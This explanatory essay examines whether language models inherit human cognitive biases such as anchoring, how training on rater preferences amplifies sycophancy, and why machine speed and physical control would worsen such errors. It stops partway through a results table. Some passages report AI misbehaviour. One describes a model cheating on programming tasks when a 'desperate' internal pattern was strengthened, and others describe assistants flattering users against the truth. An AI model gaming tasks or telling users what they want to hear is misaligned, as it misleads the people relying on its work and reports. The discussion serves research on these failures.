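# Human-like errors in AI systems that act at machine speed and with physical power

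## What is the worry, and what do its terms mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn much of what they can do from text people wrote and judgements people made. Some of these systems make mistakes that resemble human ones, such as letting an irrelevant number shift an estimate or acting on an assumption they could have checked. Second opinions, appeals and cooling-off periods exist partly to catch such mistakes when people make them. The worry is that the same mistakes do more harm in a system that acts faster than people can step in, runs in many copies at once and controls machines.

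In an everyday example, Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale of the University of Arizona had 54 students and 47 estate agents value a house, and gave them different listing prices for it. The agents had nine years of experience on average, according to Lin's *Psychological pitfall in pricing properties*, but their valuations still followed the listing price. A popular account of an experiment of this kind on interest.co.nz, a New Zealand news site, reports that 81% of the agents said the price they had seen had no effect on them and that they had relied on their knowledge of the market. Only 63% of the lay people said the same, though their valuations were not very different from the agents'. These percentages are second-hand and deserve some caution. If they are right, expertise made the agents more confident in their reasons but did little to protect them from the influence of the listing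 price.

The effect can be large. *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, a later field experiment, found an "anchoring index" of 67% for estate agents. The index is the difference between two groups' estimates divided by the difference between the numbers they saw, so at 67% an extra $100,000 on the list price adds about $67,000 to the valuation. List prices usually carry some information about what a house is worth, so relying on them is a reasonable habit, and that habit is why an invented price shifts estimates so much in an experiment.

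Now suppose a lender uses a program to value houses. At one second per house, it values 3,600 houses an hour. If it relies on the list price as the agents did, and under each figure prints a fluent paragraph about the neighbourhood and the roof, a reader of any one valuation will see nothing wrong. Someone may compare the figures with actual sales some months later, but the lender will already have lent the money.

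### The argument in separate claims

That story runs together five claims, and each of them could be false while the others are true.

1. AI systems acquire human-like errors. This fails if training removes the errors, or if the resemblance is superficial and the mistakes have some other cause.
2. The systems' explanations can hide the errors. People often rationalise, which means that they give reasons for a conclusion they reached on other grounds. If a system's stated reasons do reflect what produced its answer, a careful reader can find the fault in them.
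3. Speed leaves less time for correction. The quantity that matters is the time to stop, the interval between the first wrong action and the moment when someone or something halts the system. A fast system with an equally fast brake may be no worse than a slow one.
4. Copies repeat the errors. One agent's bad habit stays with that agent's clients, whereas copies of one program may have correlated errors, meaning that they tend to go wrong on the same cases. If they go wrong on different cases, comparing or averaging their answers helps.
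5. Physical control makes some of the harm irreversible. A lender can revise a valuation the next morning. Nobody can take an overdose of chlorine back out of the people who drank the water.

If AI systems don't make human-like errors, this particular worry disappears, though others may remain. The other four claims concern how much harm an error does and how long it lasts, and they apply whether or not the error is human-like. Someone can therefore reject the idea that machines inherit human habits of thought and still have good reason to care about speed.

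### Heuristics and biases

A heuristic is a rule of thumb that saves effort and usually works, but fails predictably in some situations. The standard account is *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, which begins with an example from eyesight. The more sharply people see an object, the closer they judge it to be. This usually works, but in poor visibility they consistently overestimate distances. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judge probabilities and quantities by similar shortcuts, which also fail predictably.

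Their best-known demonstration of anchoring, the pull of a previously mentioned number on a later estimate, used a wheel of fortune. The experimenters spun the wheel in front of participants to produce a number between 0 and 100. They then asked participants whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and what they thought the percentage was. Participants who saw a 10 gave a median estimate of 25, and those who saw a 65 gave 45. A 55-point difference on the wheel thus moved the median estimate by 20 points, an anchoring index of about 36%. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

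A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgement from a stated norm. The norm has to be stated, because otherwise "bias" means little more than "an answer I dislike" (and psychologists still dispute whether the shortcuts deserve to count as errors at all). Another of the 1974 experiments has an unusually clean norm. Participants read short personality sketches and judged how likely it was that each described an engineer and not a lawyer. One group learned that the sketches came from a pool of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, the other that the pool held 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. Bayes' rule, the rule of probability for updating a belief on evidence, gives the odds after reading a sketch as

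odds after = (how much better the sketch fits an engineer than a lawyer) × (odds before).

The sketch is the same for both groups, so the first factor cancels when we compare their odds. The ratio of the first group's odds to the second's should have been (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or about 5.4, whatever the sketch contained. In fact the two groups gave essentially the same probabilities. When the sketch contained no useful information, both groups said 50%.

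Training in statistics only partly protected people from these errors. Tversky and Kahneman found similar errors in experienced researchers when they judged intuitively. They also explained that people seldom notice such errors because hardly anyone keeps a tally of their predictions grouped by stated confidence. Without one, a person wouldn't discover that only half of the things they called 90% certain came true.

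Tversky and Kahneman also report a betting experiment by Bar-Hillel. Most people preferred a bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that is 90% red to a bet on a single draw from a bag that is half red, even though the seven draws have only a 48% chance of success (0.9 to the seventh power). People overestimate the chance that every step in a chain will succeed, and underestimate the chance that at least one of many parts will fail. A reader who gives each of the five claims an 80% chance, and treats them as independent, should give all five together only 33%. The same arithmetic is also a reason not to be complacent, because a system that makes a thousand independent decisions, each 99.9% safe, has a 63% chance of at least one failure.

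### Three meanings of "bias", and some terms from AI

"Bias" has two other common meanings. Statisticians use it for the part of a system's error that recurs in the same direction, as opposed to variance, the part that changes from one run to the next. In public debate it usually means prejudice against a social group. Writers do not always distinguish these meanings, and some researchers classify stereotyped answers as cognitive bias. The argument about speed and physical power concerns cognitive bias in the narrower sense of errors of judgement, not prejudice in AI systems, which has its own literature.

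A cognitive bias does not always produce a statistical bias, as the wheel of fortune experiment shows. If every participant sees a different number, the anchors pull the estimates in different directions, and averaging cancels some of the error. The cognitive bias then appears largely as variance. If everyone sees the same number, it pulls every estimate the same way, and averaging does not remove the error. A program prone to anchoring may therefore be erratic when its copies read different forms and consistently wrong when they all read the same one.

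A language model is a system that learns to predict text, and most current AI assistants run on one. In pretraining, the model learns from a very large body of mostly human text. In post-training, it learns further from instructions, ratings and tasks. A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer, and a reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long one. An AI agent acts through software tools or machines. It can send a payment or open a valve, while a plain chatbot can only recommend doing so.

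We can test whether a language model has a cognitive bias without deciding whether it has a mind. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines such a bias as a systematic, reproducible deviation from the correct answer on tasks where that answer can be computed. The researchers ask a model each question twice, once with a trigger and once without, and count the difference as the bias. For anchoring, the trigger might be a question about whether a disease's prevalence is more or less than 80%. A biased model then gives a higher estimate than it gives after a low number. The researchers found biases in all three models they tested and suggest that models may acquire them from human writing, though their measurements do not prove this.

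### Wiener's slow humans and Bostrom's fast minds

The parts of the argument have separate histories. The part about speed goes back at least to Wiener (1960), *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that people cannot always interfere with a machine, even though they made it. He granted that they may be able to understand any machine sooner or later, but the machine may finish its task first, and then their criticism comes too late to be of use. He compared this to a car that may hit the wall before its driver can see the danger and react.

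Wiener also argued that an off switch helps only if the operator knows when to use it. A patient with ataxia may have sound muscles and still be unable to stand, because he cannot sense his body's position. Similarly, an operator whose machine handles data faster than he can follow may not know that he should switch it off until it is too late. Wiener's example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The owner learns of the problem too late even though it develops over months, so a slow process with poor reporting can be as hard to correct as a fast one.

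Wiener also anticipated part of the difficulty about explanations. Draughts programs of his day could learn to beat their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play, and he saw that such methods leave the designer without a working understanding of how the machine reaches its conclusions. Those programs produced no explanations, so they could not produce misleading ones. His account leaves out human-like error. His machines resemble the genies of folklore, which grant wishes to the letter, and he expected disaster when two agencies "essentially foreign to each other" try to pursue a common purpose. The newer worry starts from the opposite observation, that the machine shares some of our faults.

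The philosopher Nick Bostrom contributed the cleanest picture of a mind like ours that runs faster, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He called it a speed superintelligence, which Pablo, in *Speed superintelligence*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines as a system that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. In a passage that Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, reproduces, Bostrom imagined the emulation of a human brain on hardware that runs it at 10,000 times normal speed. It reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. When a human friend drops a teacup, it watches the cup descend for several hours. (That is a little generous. A cup takes about 0.4 seconds to fall from table height, or just over an hour at that speed.)

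Bostrom's passage illustrates what a fast mind could do and does not mention error. But a mind that changes only in speed keeps its weaknesses too. If the original mind is prone to anchoring, the fast one anchors 10,000 times as often in a day. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter, lists arbitrary duplication as an advantage of digital minds, but the copies would have the original's bad habits as well as its skills.

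The factor of 10,000 recurs in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from If Anyone Builds It, where it rests on a comparison of hardware. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second. If matching a single firing of a neuron needed 1,000 of those switches, the hardware would still come out 10,000 times faster. This is an estimate of what hardware might permit, not a measurement of any existing system.

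The philosopher Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, applies Wiener's concern to modern computing. He describes "cybernetic gaps", differences in speed between a computation and whatever is supposed to control it. He also gives a reason to think that speed can cause errors as well as spread them: a trader who stops to double-check a signal loses to those who do not. Trading algorithms can misread news, and in 2013 oil prices jumped after the Israeli military tweeted about the Yom Kippur War of 40 years before. But Sandberg also raises the objection that large machines respond slowly however fast their controllers compute. The claims about speed and physical power therefore conflict to some extent, since a robot arm or a lorry leaves more time to intervene than a stream of trades does.

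### Two neighbouring threats

Two other dangers are easy to confuse with this one. The first is an AI that competently pursues a wrong goal. This was Wiener's main fear, and he warned that if we cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, we had better be sure that its purpose is the one we really desire. The second is deliberate misuse, in which the system does the harm that a person wants it to do.

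The valuation program can illustrate all three. Suppose its task is to estimate what a house will sell for, and the list price pulls the estimate too high. That is an error by the program's own standard, and a check against comparable sales would expose it. Suppose instead that its developers rewarded it for the number of loans completed, and it learned that high valuations close deals. Its judgement may be excellent, and more accurate reasoning would make it better at inflating valuations. In a case of misuse, a fraudster instructs the program to overvalue houses he intends to sell.

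Some real cases will fit more than one of these categories. A system that misunderstands its instructions makes an error about what its user meant and then pursues the wrong goal. A fraudster who knows that the program anchors can put a high number in the listing so that it overvalues the house. Speed, copying and physical reach can make all of these cases worse, but the remedies differ. Rechecking the evidence may correct a system that has misjudged a house's value, but it won't help a lender whose program is inflating the price on purpose.

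## How do human errors get into an AI system?

A program that values houses could come to follow list prices in at least four ways. It could learn the habit from text written by people who anchor on list prices. It could learn that the people who rate its answers prefer figures close to the one they already have in mind. It could amplify a slight bias in its training data. Or it could have too little computation to work out each value from the evidence, and start from the list price because that takes less. Only the first of these is imitation in the ordinary sense, and several can operate in one system.

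### Imitating human text

Pretraining adjusts a language model to make the actual continuation of each passage more probable, whether or not it is correct. Suppose the text includes thousands of valuations by real estate agents that are biased toward the list price. To predict those figures well, the model has to reproduce the bias, because the text contains the agents' estimates and not the true values.

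If the errors come from pretraining, a model should keep them whatever instructions it learns from afterwards. If they come from the instructions, two different pretrained models should come to resemble each other after learning from the same instructions. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested this in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* by swapping the instructions between two pretrained models with public training data, OLMo-7B and T5-11B (the numbers give their size in billions of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model). They used the instruction datasets that went with these models, Tulu-2, which consists of conversations, and Flan, which consists of single questions and answers from over a thousand language tasks. They trained each model on each dataset, and ran each of the four combinations three times with different random seeds, which change the order of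 the examples and some of the starting values.

The researchers picked T5 and OLMo because ordinary finetuning had pushed some of the models' biases in opposite directions. One test measured belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument's logic by whether its conclusion is believable. On valid arguments, finetuning had moved T5's score from −0.03 to 0.50 and OLMo's from 0.04 to −0.32.

The full test covered 32 biases, 30 of them from a benchmark with 1,000 cases per bias. As in the tests by Huang and colleagues, the model answered each question with and without a trigger, and the score was the difference between the two answers, here scaled to between −1 and 1. A positive score means the model erred in the direction people usually do.

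A model's 32 scores, listed in order, form its "bias vector". If there were only two biases, we could plot each model as a dot on a graph, with its anchoring score on the horizontal axis and its belief-bias score on the vertical axis. Models with similar scores would lie close together. The same is true of 32 scores in 32 dimensions. Itzhak and colleagues then tested whether the models formed tighter groups when sorted by pretrained model or by instruction dataset.

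The models grouped more clearly by pretrained model than by instruction dataset. When they were grouped by pretrained model, the average distance between groups was 12% larger than the distance within them, compared with 4% for instruction dataset. With finer scores, one for each scenario, an algorithm that saw no labels and had to form two groups reproduced the split by pretrained model with two exceptions. The groups still overlap a good deal. On a standard measure of separation, where 1 is perfect and random grouping scored 0.014, grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104 and grouping by instruction dataset scored 0.028.

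Itzhak and colleagues explain the grouping by a latent tendency that pretraining creates and finetuning brings out, so a bias "planted in pretraining" may not be visible until after finetuning. On the three scores they used to choose the models, neither model exceeded 0.09 before finetuning, while afterwards the scores ranged from −0.32 to 0.53. A model that has barely learned to answer questions may not answer consistently enough to show a bias. Chance also played some part, since changing only the random seed could move a score from near zero to something much larger. The average over three seeds correlated only moderately with the scores of the original finetuned models, at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

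The models are small and old by the standards of 2026. To reduce computation, the researchers used an approximate finetuning method called LoRA, which trains a limited set of added parameters, and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. They found the same grouping in versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B that other people had finetuned in full, which addresses part of the concern about the method but not the models' age. Developers now train models much more on ratings and tasks after finetuning them on instruction data, which could change their biases further.

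Testing newer models would not remove another difficulty, which is that OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture as well as in pretraining data. A bias that came from the way a network computes would persist through finetuning just as one learned from human text would. The experiment traces much of the pattern to the pretrained model, but it does not show which feature of that model is responsible, and Itzhak and colleagues do not identify the mechanism.

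### The characters a model learns

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, propose a mechanism. Training text is full of people, whose words are hard to predict without some grasp of who they are. In one of the paper's examples, a model continues a story about Linda, who asks her former colleague David for a job reference without knowing that he wants the same job. A plausible continuation depends on what each of them wants and knows. Marks and colleagues argue that a model learns many such characters in pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. If they are right, this would help explain why a change of instruction data left so much of the bias pattern in place, since the new assistant would still draw on the same stock of human traits.

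Some of the evidence comes from a model's internal activity. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters feeling one of 171 emotions. They recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories and extracted a characteristic pattern for each emotion. They then checked that the patterns followed meaning as well as wording. In one test, a user mentioned taking a painkiller, and the "afraid" pattern grew stronger as the stated dose rose to dangerous levels while the rest of the message stayed the same.

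The patterns also affect what the model does. When the researchers strengthened the "desperate" pattern, the model cheated more often on programming tasks that it could not complete honestly. When they strengthened the "calm" pattern, it cheated less. According to Anthropic's summary of this work, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), the model inherits these patterns from pretraining, and post-training shapes when they become active. Itzhak and colleagues had already reached a similar conclusion about the two stages of training by studying the behaviour of quite different models.

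This work shows that something learned from human text can affect a model's decisions much as a mood affects a person's. But cutting corners under pressure is different from anchoring, and Sofroniew and colleagues did not test for cognitive biases. They also stress that the mechanism may differ greatly from human emotion and does not show whether the model feels anything. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their account explains.

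### Copying a bias from the page

A model can also pick up a bias from its prompt. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) invented two currencies, Tenits and Tanas. They told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B that the two exchange one for one but that people prefer one of them, choosing for example 11 Tenits over 12 Tanas. The models then chose between a fixed sum in one currency and a lottery that paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal chances. When the fixed sum was 10, both options were worth the same, and in 37.5% of sessions the models followed the human preference, taking the fixed sum when it was in the popular currency but not when it was in the other. When the fixed sum was 5, half the lottery's value, they still followed the preference in 17% of sessions.

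A model might reasonably infer that people have some unstated reason to like Tenits. So in a second experiment, the prompt stated that people chose 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas, which anyone would do if the two currencies were worth the same. The models still favoured the chosen currency about as strongly. In every session, GPT-4o's written answers treated the choices as a sign of what people like.

The other experiments measured loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. A loss-aversion coefficient of 1 means equal weight, and 2 means that losing a dollar weighs as much as winning two. The models read about a fictitious experiment whose participants were either loss averse or inclined to gamble, and then decided whether to accept a series of bets. Qwen's coefficient averaged 1.74 after it read about loss-averse participants and about 0.93 after it read about gamblers.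 GPT-4o shifted in the same direction but less, averaging about 1.24 and 1.07. The number of participants in the fictitious experiment, 10,583 or 43, made no detectable difference.

Finally, the researchers supplied real scientific papers that discuss loss aversion as a bias. With no paper, GPT-4o had a coefficient of 1.09. One paper reviewed 150 studies and put the human coefficient at 1.96. After reading its abstract, GPT-4o had a coefficient of 1.79. Another paper, which Yechiam co-wrote, reanalysed the data and found only 1.07. After reading that abstract, GPT-4o had a coefficient of 1.04. The full texts had a weaker effect in the same direction, with coefficients of 1.52 and 1.08. Qwen, which read only the abstracts, moved from 1.05 to 1.17. The stronger the bias a paper reported, the stronger the bias in the model's choices, even though the paper called it a bias.

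That last prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided, so a model that bets as the people in the paper did may just be following instructions. The mimicry was also fairly easy to weaken. When GPT-4o judged a set of bets together instead of one at a time, it copied people only where the gain and the loss were equal, so copying cost it nothing.

Yechiam and Tarabeih induced all these biases through the prompt, so they did not test what a model learns from psychology papers during training. The closest evidence on training is an experiment by Berglund and colleagues, described by Marks and colleagues. The researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of a statement that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had seen no examples of such answers. A description in the training data can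 therefore change a model's behaviour. But that description was about the assistant, whereas papers on loss aversion are about people, and it's an open question whether a model would apply them to itself.

### What the raters reward

Developers also train models on human judgements. The common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare pairs of answers, a second program learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that this program scores highly. If raters are too fond of being agreed with, the model learns to agree too readily, which is a different error from the raters' own.

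Researchers call it sycophancy when an AI assistant tailors its answers to the user's beliefs. Sharma and colleagues (2023) found it in five assistants. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that Sharma's team analysed a collection of human comparisons from Anthropic and found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. Training on such preferences sometimes made answers less truthful. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering.

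However, agreeing with a user is not a fault when the user is right. To account for this, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in a later study, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded whether the user's claim deserved agreement in three collections of comparisons, including the Anthropic one. In the Anthropic data, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, with the rest tied. In Community Alignment, which has raters from five countries, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. The preference for the more agreeable answer was often largest where the user was right.

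The exceptions depended on who was rating. When a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 percentage points, while raters in Community Alignment disfavoured it by 2.3 points. A language model did the grading (it matched the majority of human graders on 92% of 299 test items), so small differences deserve little weight. The results are evidence against the idea that people generally reward flattery. Still, Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a model could learn from many cases of deserved agreement that agreement itself is rewarded.

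A weak preference can also have a strong effect. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how, and a simplified version of their analysis fits in one line. Suppose that raters choose the agreeing answer over the correcting one with probability q, and that all agreeing answers earn the same reward, as do all correcting ones. Then for a user with a false belief,

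odds of agreeing after training = odds before × (q / (1 − q))^β,

where β measures how hard the training pushes towards high reward. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time, and the model starts by agreeing with 20% of false beliefs. At β = 1 it ends up agreeing with 23% of them, at β = 10 with 65%, and at β = 20 with 93%. These inputs are invented, but they show how a ten-point lean among raters could become a habit in the model.

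By the same formula, training reduces agreement if raters choose the correction 55% of the time. If the model initially agrees with one false belief in a thousand, β = 10 raises that to only about seven in a thousand. In practice, rewards vary from answer to answer, and Shapira and colleagues show that a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can reverse the direction of the effect when training pushes strongly toward high rewards. They found that a reward for agreement was common in their computational experiments, and they propose subtracting a penalty for agreement. Their general result holds for any trait of an answer, so if raters preferred confident wording, training would make it more common in the same way, though their evidence concerns agreement.

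Many developers now use language models to judge answers, and these judges can also push a model towards inappropriate agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model against automated judges whose instructions stressed values such as supportiveness and empathy. Inappropriate agreement was about three percentage points higher than with judges told to play those values down. The researchers had searched for values likely to have this effect, and values picked at random raised inappropriate agreement in some cases and lowered it in others. They also found that putting a profile of the user directly before the question had a larger effect without any training, raising inappropriate agreement by seven percentage points across 14 models.

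### A small lean that grows

An AI system trained on human judgements can amplify a small bias in them. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half the sets were more sad, but people classified 53% of all the sets as more sad. The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on those 5,000 answers, and it classified 65% of new sets as more sad.

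To find out why, they trained the same kind of network on labels with different amounts of noise.

| Labels used for training | Share of labels that were correct | Excess of "more sad" in the labels | Excess of "more sad" in the network's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 100% | 0 points | 1 point |
| Correct labels with 3% switched | 97% | 3 points | 3 points |
| People's answers | 63% | 3 points | 15 points |
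| Random labels with a slight lean | 50% | 3 points | 50 points |

When the labels were random, the faces did not indicate the right answer, and the network called every set sad. That was the correct choice for matching the labels, because always answering "sad" matches 53% of them, whereas answering "sad" at random 53% of the time matches only 50.2%. The less a network can learn from the evidence, the more it gains by favoring the slightly more common answer.

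A language model need not enlarge a lean in its data. Pretraining rewards it for getting the proportions right, so if 53% of comparable texts use "sad", a well-trained model gives that word a probability of 53%. Drawing answers at random with those probabilities would preserve the lean, but always picking the most likely answer would produce "sad" every time. Later training on ratings can also make the proportions more lopsided, as the formula for agreement shows.

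The network's bias then passed back to people. A new group, who showed no overall bias beforehand, judged each set, saw the network's answer and could change their own. The researchers measured the judgements people made before they saw the network's answer to that set, which rules out simple copying. On average, 56% of those judgements were "sad", and 61% were in the last of six blocks. People who saw other people's answers instead showed no such change. Participants changed their answer 11% of the time when another person disagreed and 33% of the time when the network disagreed. The network's reputation explained part of the effect, because people ended at 55% rather than 61% when the researchers presented the network as another person.

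In a separate task with moving dots, people became more accurate after working with an accurate program, so the same learning can also spread good judgement. They underestimated how much a biased program had influenced them. Glickman and Sharot call the process a feedback loop, but their experiment covered only one cycle, from people to the network and back to people. They did not measure how large the bias would become if a second network learned from people influenced by the first.

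### Shortcuts without imitation

A system could also make a human-like error without any human example, because it has limited time and computation, as a person does. Psychologists use the term "resource rationality" for the general idea that a mind with limited resources does best to use shortcuts when avoiding the resulting errors would take more effort than it is worth.

Anchoring is easy to derive this way. Suppose a valuer starts from a list price that is $10,000 too high. Each comparable sale she looks up halves the remaining gap and takes effort she values at $500. The first four are worth the effort because they remove $5,000, $2,500, $1,250 and $625 of error. A fifth would remove only about $310, so she stops with an estimate that is $625 too high. If the list price had been $10,000 too low, she would have stopped $625 too low. Her estimate leans towards the number she started from,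 even though she copied nobody and stopped at the right moment given the effort involved. If each lookup took less effort, or accuracy were more valuable, her estimate would lean less.

A program with a similar limit on computation and a similar starting point would behave the same way. Language models have such a limit, because a standard model does about the same amount of computation for every word it writes. If a question needs more than that, the model must either spread the work over a written chain of thought or give a rough answer. The derivation proves only that anchoring can arise this way, not that it does in any particular model. It also doesn't show how often current models still have these biases or whether longer reasoning removes them.

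Limited capability doesn't always produce errors that look human. Marks and colleagues mention models that state that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, or that miscount the letter r in "strawberry", which few adults would do. They suggest that the model is trying to play a competent assistant but lacks the ability to do so faithfully. Limited resources lead to a human-like shortcut only where the same shortcut makes the task easier for both people and models.

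### Copied errors and lookalikes

The network that judged faces had both kinds of error. It showed almost no bias when trained on correct labels, so its bias towards "sad" did originate with people. But people chose "sad" only three points too often, while the network chose it fifteen points too often. The other twelve points came from how the network learned from noisy labels. A similar network trained on random labels reached fifty points with no human judgement to copy. An observer who knew only that the people and the network both chose "sad" too often would have attributed the network's whole error to human bias.

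To distinguish copied errors from errors caused by limited computation in a language model, researchers would have to change the human-written training text and keep everything else the same. A copied error should fade if the valuations in that text no longer stayed close to the list price. An error caused by limited computation should survive that change, shrink when the system gets more computation, and appear in systems that never learned from people. Itzhak and colleagues swapped one pretrained model for another, which changes the text and the network together, so their test can't distinguish the two causes.

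Human psychology is a better predictor of a model's errors if the model copied them from people. If a model copied anchoring, for example, the situations in which people anchor most are a reasonable guide to where the model will anchor. If its error only resembles the human one, a match on one test is much weaker evidence that it will match on the next.

It also affects how the error can be fixed. A lender whose valuation program has copied the agents' habit could retrain it on actual sale prices instead of agents' estimates, which would remove the example it was copying. But list prices carry some information, so a program with little other data would still rely on them.

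## Do current systems make the errors people make, and does longer reasoning remove them?

Current language models still anchor, meaning that an irrelevant number can pull their estimates toward it. Researchers test for biases like this by asking a question with and without an irrelevant cue. A lender could run a similar test on its valuation program by giving it the same house twice, with a different invented list price each time. For most other human biases the results conflict, and on some tests the models lean the opposite way from people. Longer reasoning helps with puzzles that have a calculable answer, but there is little evidence so far that it removes anchoring.

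### Scoring a bias

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, turns the difference between the two sets of answers into a score. The model reads a business scenario and picks one of n numbered options. Its score is

s = k × (treatment mean − control mean) / (n − 1).

The treatment mean is the average option the model picks when the scenario contains the trigger, and the control mean is the average when it doesn't. The factor k is +1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the direction people usually err. Dividing by n − 1, the largest possible shift, keeps the score between −1 and 1.

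Suppose a model estimates next year's sales growth on an 11-point scale. It picks 5.0 on average, or 7.5 if the scenario first mentions an irrelevant high number. A high number also pulls people's estimates up, so k is 1, and the score is the 2.5-point shift divided by the scale's range of 10, or 0.25. If the average had fallen to 2.5 instead, the score would have been −0.25.

Kraishan also reports the absolute value of the score, because a model that scores −0.25 is as sensitive to the irrelevant number as one that scores 0.25. A model that scores 0.25 on one scenario and −0.25 on another averages zero, but its average absolute score is 0.25. Some researchers use one-sided scales. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) gives 1 for the biased answer, 0.5 for an ambiguous one and 0 for the correct one, which leaves no value for a reversed effect.

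Magnitude is also flawed, because random variation can only push it up. If an unbiased model's answers on the 11-point scale vary with a standard deviation of one option, the averages from ten runs of each version will still typically differ by about a third of an option, giving a magnitude of nearly 0.04.

A score of zero doesn't prove good judgement either, since a model that always picked option 6 would also score zero. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that people's heuristics succeed in many situations, so whether to remove one from a model should depend on how well it performs.

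### From GPT-3 to a benchmark of 30 biases

The first tests borrowed their questions from psychology. Binz and Schulz (2023) gave GPT-3 classic vignettes and, as Kraishan recounts, found several human-like errors. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) then found that intuitive errors present in earlier GPT models had weakened or vanished in ChatGPT. GPT-4 answered more than 90% of their questions correctly, according to Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*

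The same review describes a study by Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), which found that models were often irrational, but not in the way people are. Many of the models' wrong answers came from slips in calculation, or from sound reasoning followed by a wrong conclusion. A wrong answer to a question that tests for bias is therefore not always a human-like error.

Malberg and colleagues (2025) built a much larger test, covering 30 biases in 200 management scenarios, and ran it on 20 models. They reported behaviour consistent with human biases across all 20. The scenarios are less recognisable than the famous vignettes, which may have appeared many times in the models' training data.

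Knipper and colleagues (2025) found biased answers in 18% to 57% of cases, depending on the model and the bias. Framing, or how a question describes the same facts, affected two reasoning models less than the others, but these two had no comparable advantage on other biases. Many psychologists would have expected a broader advantage, because in dual-process theories fast intuition produces biases and slow deliberation can override them. If a chain of thought works like deliberation, biases should shrink as the chain gets longer.

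### Thirty scenarios, with and without thinking

Kraishan tested that prediction on 30 of Malberg's scenarios, five for each of six biases. The seven models came from four families, and within each family Kraishan compared answers given with and without thinking first. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, both sets of answers came from the same model. DeepSeek-R1 and the thinking version of Qwen3 have no setting to turn thinking off, so Kraishan compared them with related models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Instruct, which may differ in other ways. Each model answered each version of each question ten times at every setting, for 12,350 calls in total.

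The reasoning models were not less biased in any family. Their average bias magnitude was 0.031 higher, with a 95% interval from −0.010 to +0.074. If there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would arise about 16% of the time (p = .157), so the result doesn't show that thinking makes models worse. But it does count against a large benefit, because the interval includes average reductions of only up to about 0.01, compared with GPT-5.1's average magnitude of 0.243 without thinking.

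To see whether more thinking helped, Kraishan asked the reasoning models to think for up to 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 tokens (the words and word fragments that models read and write). The requests went through a service that forwards them to several providers, and the requests had quite different effects.

| Model | Average thinking with thinking off | Limit of 1,024 tokens | Limit of 4,096 tokens | Limit of 8,192 tokens |
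|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,188 (ignored the setting) | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
| Qwen3 | 1,074 (ignored the setting) | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

Claude kept within the three limits on thinking but never came close to the larger ones. For GPT-5.1, the service converted the limits into a general effort level, and the model thought for the same short time at each. DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the lowest limit in 79% of calls. A researcher who recorded only the requested limits would have wrongly reported an eightfold increase in thinking.

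Kraishan therefore compared bias with the number of tokens each model used. No model's bias fell reliably as it thought more. GPT-5.1's rose slightly, but that comparison is effectively between some thinking and none. Only Claude's amount of thinking varied much with the limit, from nothing to several hundred tokens (perhaps a page of text). The longest average for any question was about 3,400 tokens, so the experiment covers short and moderate deliberation and provides little evidence about a model that works on a problem for an hour.

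### Errors that lean the other way

The signed scores were more surprising. Anchoring was the only bias that ran in the human direction in all seven models.

| Bias | What people tend to do | Average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Move an estimate towards a number they have just seen | +0.163 | +0.111 to +0.215 |
| Availability | Overrate the chance of things that come easily to mind | −0.035 | −0.068 to +0.005 |
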